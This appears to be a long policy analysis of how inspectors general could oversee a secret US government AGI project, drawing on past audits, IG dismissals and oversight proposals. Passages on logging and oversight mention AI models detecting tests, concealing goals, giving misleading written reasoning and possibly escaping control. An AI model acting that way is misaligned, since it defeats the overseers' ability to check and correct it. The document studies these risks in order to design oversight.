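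The later boat-strike review doesn't fit this explanation, because the office started it without a request. The Labor Department's inquiry into its secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, doesn't fit either. The department's inspector general, Anthony D'Esposito, is a former Republican congressman whom CREW had criticized over his ethics record. He investigated allegations including that she had committed travel fraud and improperly steered grants. Her chief of staff and deputy chief of staff resigned. Goldsmith found it puzzling that the White House allowed the inquiry while she still seemed to have Trump's favor. In the Homeland Security dispute, the inspector general had also begun investigating before he asked Congress for help.

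Some requirements from Congress have also done little good. Trump ignored the notice rule when he dismissed inspectors general in 2025. CIGIE had a legal mandate and Republican defenders in the Senate, but the budget office withheld most of its money.

Inspectors general had also been publishing the war reports for more than a decade, so a missing one would have been obvious. It's debatable whether Hegseth's prohibition power covers such a report. Congress probably protects an inspector general's work best when it requires regular, specific reports and has members who will notice if one doesn't arrive.

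The target of the investigation also matters. D'Esposito was examining a cabinet member's personal conduct, which a president can disown by dismissing one person. Trump personally championed the boat strikes, and in that case the inspector general hesitated, then avoided the hardest question. A national AGI project would probably also have the president's support, so the boat strikes are the better guide to how an inspector general might treat it.

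Critics such as CREW go further than Goldsmith and argue that appointees with ties to agency heads can't be independent. Moring's Iran report and D'Esposito's inquiry are evidence against the strongest version of that view. Moring's office also reported in May that the Pentagon may have broken the law by cutting back a program to reduce civilian deaths (Stars and Stripes 2026). But a loyal inspector general can do a lot of damage by choosing what not to investigate, and outsiders seldom learn of those choices. Moring's freeze on the boat-strike proposal became public only because the New York Times found out about it.

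### The administration's case for the changes

A spokesman for the White House budget office defended withholding CIGIE's money by saying that inspectors general had "become corrupt, partisan" and in some cases had lied to the public. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities notes that he gave no evidence. In his letters to Congress about acting inspectors general, Trump instead made the constitutional argument that the officials belong to the executive branch and Congress can't limit his power to remove them.

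A more practical argument is that an inspector general has wide discretion over which programs to examine, and a president who won an election by promising to cut waste may reasonably want someone who shares that priority. An outsider who distrusts the agency's leaders can also take up their time with investigations. Bell's description of his role is much easier to defend if it means looking for fraud in programs the president wants to fix than if it means not examining the president's own projects.

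The charge of partisanship doesn't fit some of the dismissed officials well. Trump himself nominated Storch as the NSA's inspector general, and the Senate confirmed him without opposition before President Biden moved him to the Defense Department. Trump kept Joseph Cuffari at Homeland Security despite his colleagues' findings of misconduct, which made Cuffari an obvious candidate for dismissal if the aim was to remove bad inspectors general.

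### How much of this applies to a secret program?

The Signal, boat-strike and Iran cases all began with events the public already knew about, and The Atlantic had printed Hegseth's messages. Members of Congress could therefore ask for a report, journalists could point out when one was late, and readers could compare the findings with officials' claims. A secret AI program would face none of this outside pressure. Even 5 U.S.C. 419 would not help, because it covers military operations and not the development of a weapon or a model.

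Inspectors general do examine secret matters. In February 2026 the Defense Department's inspector general issued an advisory on the military's targeting methods. The office published the title in its list of reports, with a note that no redacted version exists. Nobody without access can tell how good the advisory was, whether the auditors softened their findings, or whether the department followed their advice, so the public cases can't show how well inspectors general are doing their secret work.

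Secrecy could give an agency head less reason to stop a report, because a classified report that only a few committee members can read is less embarrassing than a public one. But secrecy also makes the report easier to ignore, and Hegseth kept his job even after a critical report that was public.

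## What have inspectors general examined about AI so far?

Since 2020 the inspectors general of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence community have published several reviews of AI. The inspectors general examined whether officials were protecting AI data, supervising contractors, writing required policies and adopting the technology fast enough. None of the reviews aimed to determine how a model behaves, which would matter most in a secret AI project.

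### Data security, contracts and spending

In June 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) finished its *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), which examined the department's rules for AI and the security of its AI projects. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department had set up in 2018 to spread the use of AI, had missed a March 2020 deadline for publishing those rules, according to C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020). The auditors also wanted a standard definition of AI and an accurate way to track projects. Without these, the department could not reliably count its AI projects.

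The security findings were more concrete. A news summary, ExecutiveGov's *DoD IG*, reports that four parts of the department and two contractors had applied security controls inconsistently. DoD OIG recommended that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps monitor their networks for unusual activity and secure their data centers, server racks and keys. Auditors can check a lock or an access log without understanding an AI model, so inspectors general are probably already better at this than at any other part of AI oversight.

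In January 2022, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) reported on Project Maven, which uses machine learning to pick out objects in military imagery. *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* examined whether two Army offices and the Maven team had monitored the project's contracts as procurement rules require. MeriTalk reported that they had done so for four contracts and one cooperative agreement, but that the Maven team had not documented its methods. The inspector general warned of "lapses" as the program grew and its staff changed, according to Defense One (2022).

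According to C4ISRNET, the office recommended that the Maven team put its procedures in writing and that the department's acquisition chief consider whether other programs should adopt them. An undated DoD OIG entry lists the second recommendation as open. The evaluators did not check whether Maven's software identified objects correctly, so the project could have passed even if the software had mistaken ambulances for military trucks.

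Inspectors general would have particular trouble auditing what the intelligence agencies spend on AI, because many of those agencies can't fully account for their money. The Intelligence Community Inspector General hires an accounting firm to audit the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the firm could not give an opinion on the accounts for fiscal year 2024 or 2025. For 2024, the firm could not confirm that the property and equipment in the accounts existed or what they were worth, according to the inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). An agency without a reliable list of its own equipment would struggle to show an auditor what it had spent on a secret model. Only one intelligence agency has achieved a clean audit, according to the House intelligence bill of July 2026, as reported by Federal News Network.

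### Late policies at the Defense Department

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center later became part of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) examined how well the new office made AI strategy and policy, and how it bought and developed AI products. DoD OIG found that this office, too, was late in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. Robert Storch, then the inspector general, thought the resulting lack of clarity could hold back the department's use of AI. ExecutiveGov reported that he recommended the office publish the plan, sort through the existing guidance and approve a policy. President Trump dismissed Storch ten weeks after the report came out.

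The inspector general identified the department's lack of basic rules for AI in the first audit in 2020, but more than four years later the department still lacked some of them.

GAO, Congress's audit agency, has examined some matters that the inspector general's reviews left out. In June 2023 it reported that the department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. The Maven evaluation had raised a narrower version of this problem when it suggested that other programs adopt one team's procedures. In December 2023 GAO found that the department had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce, and so could not tell whether it had the people it needed. Neither the 2020 audit nor the Maven evaluation had set out to examine the workforce. Like the inspector general's reviews, these GAO reports were about management and did not test the models.

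### An audit duty meant to speed up adoption

Congress gave inspectors general their clearest duty concerning AI in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, which became law on December 23, 2022. The Act required the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and their inspectors general to audit progress within two years.

The IC IG finished an audit of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in December 2024. The auditors asked what AI the office was developing or buying, what was slowing adoption, how well the director coordinated with other agencies, and how far the office had carried out the Act. They found "some barriers" and continuing progress, and made no recommendations. A classified annex contains further details.

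The Energy Department's inspector general completed a parallel audit the same month, using audit steps that the IC IG's office supplied. Its report, *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), tested the department's intelligence office against 13 requirements of the Act. The Director of National Intelligence was responsible for leading 11 of them, and 10 of those were not fully in place. For example, the director's guidance on choosing promising new technologies to fund was due in June 2023, but Energy officials did not expect it until 2025. Most of the other deadlines had also passed. After the auditors finished their fieldwork, a department official told them the director had begun to circulate a draft AI policy.

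The IC IG may have covered these missed deadlines in the classified annex, but in public the Energy Department's auditors were blunter about the Director of National Intelligence than the director's own inspector general was.

The Energy Department's inspector general also found that the department's intelligence office had not sent Congress a report on its AI work that was due in June 2023. The office's chief information officer had no experience of implementing AI and planned to rely on the controls used for ordinary computer systems. The inspector general recommended that the office send the report, keep seeking money for AI and train its officials. Managers accepted all three recommendations and promised the report by February 28, 2025. Trump dismissed Teri Donaldson, the inspector general who signed the audit, in January 2025, before she could check whether they met that deadline.

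The auditors worked at the department's Washington headquarters, where they interviewed federal staff and read documents. They left out AI that the national laboratories develop with money from other intelligence agencies, so the audit would not have covered a powerful model that the CIA paid a laboratory to build.

Other inspectors general also reported slow progress. The Justice Department's inspector general made three recommendations to the FBI, including that it send Congress a report on its use of AI in intelligence collection, according to FedScoop. In April 2025, Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* found that the Treasury's intelligence office had no AI. Fourteen months later, the president gave the Treasury joint responsibility for the framework that gives the government early access to the most capable models, though a different part of the department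 may handle that work.

Congress had a reasonable motive for asking about speed. Inspectors general exist partly to find waste, and an agency that takes years to adopt a useful tool wastes money and may fall behind foreign rivals. But auditors looking for "barriers" to adoption could easily count a careful safety review as one. The Energy Department's auditors avoided this mistake by stressing that the intelligence office also needed "guard rails". Even so, in the Act, Congress asked them to find out how far the agency had got with AI, and they could do that fully without checking whether any of it worked.

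### Could an inspector general's office test a model?

Auditors can interview officials and read documents to establish that an agency has a policy on testing and has trained people to follow it. To establish that a model behaves the same way in use as it did in the tests, they would also need the model itself, secure computers powerful enough to run it, and people who know how to design tests that the model can't easily recognize.

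The intelligence community's inspectors general have known for years that they were short of such resources. C4ISRNET's *Where is the investment in AI oversight asks inspector general* (2019) reported that Michael Atkinson, then the IC IG, warned in 2019 of the need for "sufficient focus on and investments in" AI oversight. Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019) reports that his office then chose AI as a subject for review, while inspectors general were struggling to sort and analyze large amounts of data.

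The office's more recent reports suggest that it still has basic problems with technology. The Intelligence Community Inspector General acknowledged in 2026 that, despite its legal right of "direct access", it lacks "organic technical access" to most records outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its staff often have to ask an agency to retrieve records for them. Those who retrieve them may work closely with, or even for, the subject of an investigation, which gives them a chance to hide information. The office wants Congress to pay for secure systems that would let its staff get the records themselves.

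The office has also not yet finished a simpler task. In 2019 Congress told it to set up a system that would notify it of relevant whistleblower complaints at other intelligence agencies. Seven years later, a few of the agencies' inspectors general take part, and someone compiles their reports by hand. Since the office can't yet exchange complaints automatically, it is unlikely to have its own facility for testing advanced AI, though it gives details of its staff only in the classified version of its report.

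The IC IG could contract out tests of AI models if the testers had the right clearances, as it already does with its financial audits and its annual review of information security. In early 2026 it also created a Special Projects Branch, a team from several disciplines that carries out urgent reviews without taking staff from other work. The branch would be a sensible place for a few AI specialists.

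The Defense Department's inspector general has far more staff, and its 2020 audit shows that it can assess the security of computer networks, but judging whether a model is deceptive or dangerous takes a different skill. The Energy Department's office ran its AI audit through a division for cyber assessments and data analysis. That is a reasonable starting point, but the audit did not use the division's technical skills to examine any AI system.

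### What newer laws add

The IC IG says its earlier AI work prompted several provisions in the intelligence act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed as part of the annual defense law in December 2025. One section of that law could help auditors a lot because it requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate how well the agency's AI performs, including its safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602*, 2025).

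Auditors compare what an agency does with what a rule requires. Before this requirement, an agency that never measured a model's safety might have broken no specific law. Now an inspector general can ask for the evaluation and report that it is missing or weak. The same section encourages intelligence agencies to share models, including the weights. A flaw in one agency's model could therefore spread to others, which is a good reason for the IC IG to examine it, but the section doesn't require any inspector general to do so.

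The bills for the following year mostly follow this pattern. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes 11 sections on AI. These give new tasks to the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA, the agencies' AI officers and a research agency, and the committee's summaries of them mention no inspector general. One section would have the director review how intelligence agencies, which the director oversees, use AI to help choose targets for lethal strikes. The committee did order an independent audit elsewhere in the report, directing GAO to audit the agencies' help with vetting student visas.

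Some of the proposed sections would still give inspectors general better evidence. The director would have to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deployed it. The bill, as the committee sent it to the full Senate, would also require the director to consider rules for logging everything that AI agents do to intelligence data, along with the inputs that led to each action (U.S. Congress). AI agents are systems that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each step. With complete logs, an investigator could reconstruct what an agent had done and on whose behalf.

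The Senate bill would also have the NSA's AI security center offer a secure place where academic and private researchers could test companies' models before release, if the companies agreed. Inspectors general lack this kind of facility, but that section of the bill doesn't mention them as users.

The House bill would "significantly" increase spending on the most capable models for intelligence and cyber missions. It would also give the IC IG law enforcement powers, but those would be of little use for judging whether a model is safe.

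A legal duty matters because offices that are short of money do their required work first. In the six months to March 2025, the IC IG delayed or deferred all of its discretionary work to clear a backlog of tasks from Congress. An AI audit that nobody had ordered would have been delayed too.

### Frontier models and early access

The closest thing to a public review of AI in actual intelligence work is a joint evaluation by the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA. Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML* reported their announcement that they would assess how the NSA was integrating AI into signals intelligence, the interception of communications. Their stated objective is again to check compliance, this time with Defense Department and intelligence community guidance on AI. They might classify most of their findings because the subject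 is so sensitive.

These published reports include no review of frontier models, the industry's term for its most capable systems, and none appears on the IC IG's list of 12 projects under way at the end of March 2026. By then the office had more freedom to choose its work and had picked six of the 12 itself. One is an inspection of a "sensitive" program that the public version does not name, so it could conceivably involve AI. Another examines how intelligence agencies share information with private companies, though the description doesn't mention AI developers. A third assesses whether oversight offices, including some outside the intelligence community, can get and protect classified information.

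The list also can't show whether anyone is examining the early-access process, because it predates the president's June 2026 order for that process. DoD OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Oversight Plan* (2025) is even older. The Defense Department's inspector general can add projects during the year in response to a new law, a hotline complaint or a request, so a review may have begun since then. The first IC IG semiannual report that could list such a review is the one for April to September 2026.

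## Can an audit restrain decisions that are made in days or weeks?

Auditors compare what an agency did with a rule it should have followed. This usually takes months, and the managers of a secret AI project could make several major decisions in that time. Audits therefore help least where no rule exists, where managers decide quickly and where nobody can undo the result. An inspector general can shorten the wait with urgent letters, fixed reporting dates and automated log checks. These measures can influence the next decision, but only someone with the power to refuse approval can reliably stop the current one, and that person shouldn't be the inspector general.

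### Why an audit takes months

Under government auditing standards, auditors who report a problem normally have to show what rule applied, what happened instead, why it happened, and what harm it did or could do. They also send the agency a draft and consider its comments.

The review of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's Signal messages covered one group chat and took more than eight months from request to final report. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee requested it on March 26, 2025. DoD OIG received a written statement from Hegseth, the main witness, four months later, on July 25. A department lawyer suggested changes to the draft on September 24, without documents to support them, and the office issued the final report ten weeks later, on December 2.

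Auditors have a harder job when there is no rule. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the designers of a nuclear reactor must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. An auditor can check a design against that number. The government's main guidance on AI risk sets no comparable limit, so an auditor who thinks managers took too big a risk with a model has no limit to measure the risk against.

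An inspector general can still report that the rule is missing. The Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general did this in a study, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, of AI chat tools that clinical staff were using at the time. According to FedScoop, the office found that the department had provided the tools without proper oversight, which created "risks for patient safety" and made errors harder to monitor. But the agency then has to write the rule, and the Defense Department still lacked some basic AI rules four years after its inspector general first pointed out the gap.

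### Five reviews and their dates

The table includes one AI review, a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) had adopted Maven, the military's system for finding objects in images. The NGA analyzes satellite pictures and other imagery.

| Review | Decision or event | Start of review | Report | Publication | Time from event to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance program | October 4, 2001 | July 10, 2008 | July 10, 2009 | July 10, 2009 (summary); April 2015 (redacted full report) | 7 years 9 months |
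| CIA detention review | August 1, 2002 | January 2003 | May 7, 2004 | August 24, 2009 (redacted) | 1 year 9 months |
| Signal evaluation | March 15, 2025 | March 26, 2025 (request) | December 2, 2025 | By December 4, 2025 | 8½ months |
| First Iran war report | February 28, 2026 | May 12, 2026 | September 2026 | September 14, 2026 | 6½ months |
| NGA Maven evaluation | 2022 | September 9, 2024 | February 10, 2026 | None | More than 3 years |

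The review of the surveillance program was late mostly because it started late. Five inspectors general began their joint review only when a law of July 10, 2008 required it, as they explain in their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The full report was entirely classified until agencies released parts of it almost six years later, in April 2015, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Further-Declassified Version*.

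For the CIA, the table counts from August 1, 2002, the date of the Justice Department's legal opinion, because the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Special Review* (2004) compared the use of the waterboard with that opinion. The ACLU's *CIA Office of Inspector General's May 2004 Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2009) gives the release date.

The public got the two recent Defense Department reports much faster. Inside Defense's *DOD IG report on SECDEF's use of Signal messaging app* (2025) carried the Signal report two days after the date on it. The Associated Press' *US watchdog tallies Iran war's hit to weapons stockpiles, military bases and more* (2026) covered the Iran report the day it was released.

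The Maven evaluation is the closest of the five to an audit of a secret AI project, and it was slow. The NGA took control of Maven in 2022, according to MeriTalk. The inspectors general announced their evaluation two years later, in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2024), and took another 17 months to finish it. They evaluated how effectively the NGA had integrated Maven into its work and supplied it to the military. The office lists the report as classified, with no redacted version, so only people with access know the findings.

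Agencies can then take years to act on a report. On June 29, 2026, the Defense Department's inspector general opened a review of unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports, including the Maven evaluation. The oldest was a classified August 2023 report on intelligence agencies' use of language software, according to the inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). Some of its recommendations had been open for almost three years.

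### How many decisions pass before the first finding

If an audit takes T months to produce its first finding, a project that makes a major decision every D months will make about T/D decisions before then. The Signal evaluation took a little over eight months from the request. In that time, an AI project that made a major decision every month would make eight, and one that made a major decision every two weeks would make about 18. The Maven evaluation took 17 months, in which the same projects would make 17 and 37.

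A faster audit helps only if the project doesn't speed up as much. If an inspector general's office cut its audits from eight months to four, but the project used its own AI to make decisions twice as often, the project would still make just as many decisions during each audit.

President Bush renewed the surveillance program about every 45 days, so he had probably renewed it six or seven times before the White House gave the NSA's inspector general access. He had authorized it more than 40 times by the time it ended in January 2007, and the five inspectors general still hadn't begun their joint review.

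T/D leaves out how many decisions are still to come. In a two-year project with a major decision every month, an eight-month audit that started on the first day could still influence 16 of the 24 decisions, while a 17-month audit could influence seven. Later models will probably be more capable, so the remaining decisions may well be the most important. Whether the findings would still be useful by then depends on what the auditors found.

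Findings about a model's abilities can go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test on which people can solve every task. The best models scored under 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). An audit that began in March and moved as fast as the Signal evaluation would have been describing the March models in November.

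One test doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and an auditor's finding that a model can't do something may soon be out of date. Findings about people stay useful longer because they bear on later reports too. If managers left a failed safety test out of one report, Congress would want to know that before trusting their report on the next model.

### The decisions at stake

Hastings-Woodhouse lists points at which a government AGI project should have to justify continuing. They include the start of the main training run, the first internal use of the finished model, and each expansion of the systems, data or computing power it can access. The list also includes the model's use in military or intelligence operations.

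Training runs are the decisions best suited to audits because managers have to arrange chips, electricity and money well in advance, which creates records and gives an inspector general time to ask questions. Managers can also stop a run partway through. But once the model exists, a spy can steal it, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model might escape human control even before training ends.

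After training, the project's engineers might use the model to write code or help design its successor. If auditors later found that the model was unreliable or deceptive, the engineers would have to check everything it had worked on.

Managers could widen a model's permissions in an afternoon. They might let it read another database or run code without a person's approval, and they might not consider such changes important enough to record as major decisions. They could withdraw the permissions just as quickly, but they couldn't recover information that the model had already sent elsewhere.

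Operational decisions can be the quickest, and the military already seems to be using AI in them. Forethought, a research organization, cites reports that Anthropic's Claude was involved in the US raid on Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and helped with targeting in the Iran war. If a model recommends the wrong building as a target, an auditor can find out why afterward but can't reverse the strike.

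### What an inspector general can do sooner

Expecting an audit can affect managers' decisions before it starts. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel when the surveillance program began, told the five inspectors general that the attorney general's approval, which the law didn't require, would have value "prospectively" if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the program. So officials were thinking about inspectors general years before the joint review, but they responded by getting legal cover, much of it from one lawyer, and went ahead with the program.

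For deterrence to work better than that, managers must expect auditors to examine the substance of a decision as well as the signatures, and a bad finding to have consequences for them. The government punished few people over the CIA's detention program, and Hegseth kept his job after the Signal report, so a manager who knows this history might not worry much about a bad finding.

Good records can also make a late audit useful, because they let auditors establish what happened in time to influence the next decision, but someone has to preserve them first. When the Defense Department saved a copy of the messages on Hegseth's phone, 12 days after he sent the strike details, Signal had already automatically deleted some of them. Before the first training run, the inspector general for a secret AI project should find out which test results and saved models the project will keep and for how long,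 and then check that it keeps them.

If auditors find something serious, the inspector general can send a seven-day letter instead of waiting for the final report. A week is fast for an audit, but the letter doesn't suspend anything, so a project could still widen a model's permissions in that time. The letter works only if the auditors recognize the danger early and someone in the agency or Congress is ready to act.

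For less flagrant problems, inspectors general can issue interim alerts, which the Defense Department's office calls management advisories. In March 2026 it issued one about concerns its staff found while evaluating how Navy special warfare units deal with brain injuries. It also issued two on quantum technology, in September 2025 and January 2026. If evaluators noticed in their third week that a safety report omitted a failed AI test, they could send an advisory that month and continue with the rest of the evaluation.

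An early alert needs solid evidence, because managers will take the next one less seriously if the first proves wrong. It also has to arrive while there is still something to change. The inspectors general's interim report on the surveillance program became public in March 2009 (Aftergood, 2009, *Interim IG Report on Surveillance Program Released*), more than two years after the program had ended.

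Auditors would have the best chance of giving a timely warning if they worked alongside the project team from the beginning. They could read test results as engineers produced them and watch managers make decisions, as resident examiners do at some large banks. They would already be on the access list when a problem arose. The inspector general would need enough technical staff to stay with the project for years, and a way to keep them independent of the people they see every day. Rotating them is one option, but each replacement would have to be read in to the program.

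### Reports on a fixed schedule

Inspectors general already report every quarter on some military operations. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear (OSS)* (2026), about the boat strikes, came out 30 days after the end of the quarter it covered, on July 30. By then, anything that happened on the first day of that quarter, April 1, was nearly four months old.

The first Iran war report took longer, 76 days from the end of its quarter. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *Inspectors General Initiate Coordinated Oversight for Operation Epic Fury* (2026) had announced that the report would come out in the fall. A known date makes it harder for an agency to bury a report, but also gives its leaders time to prepare. Goldsmith notes that Hegseth knew about the Iran report long before it was published and could have tried to delay it.

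Even with quarterly reports, a project that makes a decision every month could make three or four before Congress reads about the first. The reports would also need to cover specific facts, such as every failed safety test, because managers could answer a general question about "progress" without mentioning any failures.

Congress could require reports after certain events as well as on set dates. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed that a project's technical teams report to its leaders every quarter, each time they increased "effective compute" by a set multiple, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. When she wrote in 2025, the leading companies' safety policies called for new tests each time effective compute grew by a factor of two (OpenAI), four (Anthropic) or six (Google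 DeepMind).

Tying reports to a project's progress would help audits keep up with decisions, because a project that moved faster would have to report more often. If the inspector general received these reports at the same time as the project's leaders, the office might learn of a new AI capability within days. But the teams would have to run the right tests and report the results honestly, and the inspector general would still need to check that they had.

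### Compulsory logs and automated flagging

Forethought accepts that government work will be harder for people to oversee once AI does it at high speed, so it proposes using AI for oversight too. Congress would require agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use, and software would flag suspicious behavior to an oversight body.

Suppose an official asks an AI agent to search a database of intercepted messages. The system would record the official's name, the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, the files it opened and what it did with them. A second AI would check the log against the agency's rules. If the agent had searched for messages from an opposition politician, the second AI could alert a cleared investigator within minutes, whereas an ordinary audit might not begin for a year.

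Forethought would ideally have the alerts go to a congressional committee or to something like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some surveillance in secret. An inspector general's office would also be a sensible recipient, because it has investigators and a right to the agency's records.

Forethought also argues that AI work may be easier to audit than human work, because a model writes out its reasoning and leaves a record of what it does. A human analyst who runs a prohibited search leaves no record of her reasoning, and if she resigns, most inspectors general can't make her explain. An AI agent might leave a complete account of the same search, and other AI systems could read millions of such accounts.

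This is a good argument where AI does the work, but it assumes that a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behavior. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can detect tests and conceal their goals. Investigators should therefore trust the record of an agent's actions more than the agent's own explanation, as long as separate software writes the record and the agent can't edit it.

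The logs must also cover every copy of the model, and the program's managers must not be able to delete entries or turn the flagging off. Investigators then have to read the alerts. If the agents took a million actions a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, investigators would get 100 false alarms a day. An office with five cleared investigators would fall behind quickly. The office could make the software less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more real abuses.

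Logs would contain less information about the decision to build a model. Officials might make that decision by talking in a secure room, with no AI recording the conversation. Automated flagging is therefore a better check on how the government uses a model than on its decision to build one.

AI could also shorten ordinary audits. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that it would let courts, Congress and the public examine large records with much less effort. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use for official decisions, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Some model updates would count as changes to the rule the model applies, and the agency would have to go through a formal process before making them. Judges would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards, a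 principle he calls "deference to audit".

Caputo is writing about ordinary agencies, whose decisions people can challenge in court. Hardly anyone could sue over a secret model they had never heard of, but an inspector general could still use the dossier to see which version was running on a given day and what tests it had passed. Auditors might otherwise spend weeks finding that out. One evaluation of a system could also cover many decisions made with it, so the auditors' workload need not grow as fast as the number of decisions.

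### Approval in advance, and why an inspector general shouldn't give it

Under advance approval, a project needs someone else's agreement before it takes a dangerous step. Hastings-Woodhouse would give this power to a board of technical experts, with authority from Congress. At each checkpoint, the engineers would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the model was safe enough for the next step. They could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

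The main difference between her system and an audit is that her system makes the project wait when the evidence is unclear. The engineers must make a convincing case before it can proceed, whereas during an audit the project continues while the inspector general tries to prove that something is wrong.

Holding a veto would make it harder for the inspector general to audit impartially, although the office is a natural candidate for one because it already exists and has a right to the records. If the inspector general approved a training run in March and the model caused a serious security breach in June, the auditors would have to judge whether their own boss had made a mistake. The project's managers could answer any criticism by pointing to the approval, which is the kind of protection Gonzales saw in the attorney general's signature. An inspector general who had vetoed the run would have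 a personal stake in showing that it was dangerous.

A much weaker conflict of interest kept John Helgerson out of the investigation into the destroyed videotapes, because he had earlier taken part in the CIA detention review. The Inspector General Act also bars agency heads from transferring "program operating responsibilities" to an inspector general, and deciding whether a model may be used looks very much like one.

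Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the board, the auditors, and a team that estimates the chance of a catastrophe separate from one another. She draws on a 1983 report, mainly about hazardous chemicals, in which the National Research Council warned against blurring the line between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it. The Council did not recommend separate staffs, because they might communicate less. She thinks the stakes of AGI justify the separation.

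Nuclear power already works somewhat like this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors before they operate. Its inspector general takes no part in those decisions but can examine how the commission reached them.

How well advance approval works depends on the people who give it. The surveillance program had a fast approval process, which the five inspectors general later described. Before each renewal, intelligence analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. At first the analysts weren't on the program's access list and didn't know what their assessments were for. If CIA lawyers thought an assessment didn't make a compelling case for renewal, they asked for more information or revisions. No CIA director ever refused to sign an assessment. When Justice Department officials would not support renewal in March 2004, the White House counsel certified the next authorization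 without them.

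## What role do proposals for a national AGI project give an inspector general?

Most published plans for a national AGI project don't mention inspectors general. The main exception is Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 report, which suggests a special inspector general with technical staff. Congress used this kind of office to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. Both offices caught criminals and recovered money, but officials often ignored their warnings about the programs themselves. For an AGI project, Congress could forbid agency heads from blocking the office's work. It would have much more trouble protecting the office from the president, or finding AI experts who have clearances and don't work for the project.

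### A specialist audit team

Hastings-Woodhouse starts with existing watchdogs. If the project were a defense contract, the Defense Department's inspector general could oversee it, and so could GAO, which reported in 2021 on the government's program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. She also thinks inspectors general could investigate catastrophic risks from AI under their authority to look into a "substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety". But she admits that this wording could cause trouble, because experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and when it might happen. An engineer with a real concern might not be able to show that the danger was "specific".

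Her main concern about both offices is that they are unlikely to have the technical expertise to stress-test the project's safety work. People who know both AI and auditing are rare. None of the inspectors general's published AI reviews tested how a model behaves, which supports her concern.

She therefore recommends a specialized audit team and suggests a special inspector general as one way to create it. The team would check that the project followed its own safety rules and look for risks the rules didn't cover. She bases the proposal on a team at the AI company Anthropic that tries to show how the company's own safety techniques and tests could fail. While an ordinary auditor might confirm that a model had passed its safety test, this team would also ask whether the model had recognized the test and behaved well only for that reason.

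The auditors would be close to the daily work. Engineers would report dangerous capabilities to them as well as to the project's leaders. If an engineer stopped a training run, the auditors might get a written justification within the hour. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that the auditors could settle engineers' safety objections, as three-person panels do at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An engineer could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal.

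An inspector general should probably turn down that last job, like a veto over training runs, because the office couldn't impartially audit the result. Hastings-Woodhouse also places the audit team "within the project", but a special inspector general is useful mainly for being outside it. She doesn't specify who would appoint or could dismiss this official. If the project's director could do either, the team would be closer to a company's compliance department.

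### The board and the risk-monitoring team

Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilian technical experts as full members of the board that would approve each major step. In 1945 the committee that advised on the use of the atomic bomb had a panel of four physicists, but they weren't committee members and their advice wasn't binding.

Her closest model for the board's membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear-weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The energy secretary must respond to the safety board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AGI board's decisions would be binding. The AGI board would need only a simple majority for minor, reversible decisions, such as approving a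 new test.

She would limit the board to judging whether a model is safe to train or use, and leave strategy to other officials. She concedes that safety and strategy overlap, because board members who feared that China was about to overtake the United States might accept more risk.

The board's members may be harder to protect from dismissal now than when she proposed it. Nine months later, the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president must be able to dismiss the heads of an agency that exercises executive power. A board that could stop a government project from training a model would very likely count as such an agency. The president could then replace members who voted against training a model with nominees who would approve it.

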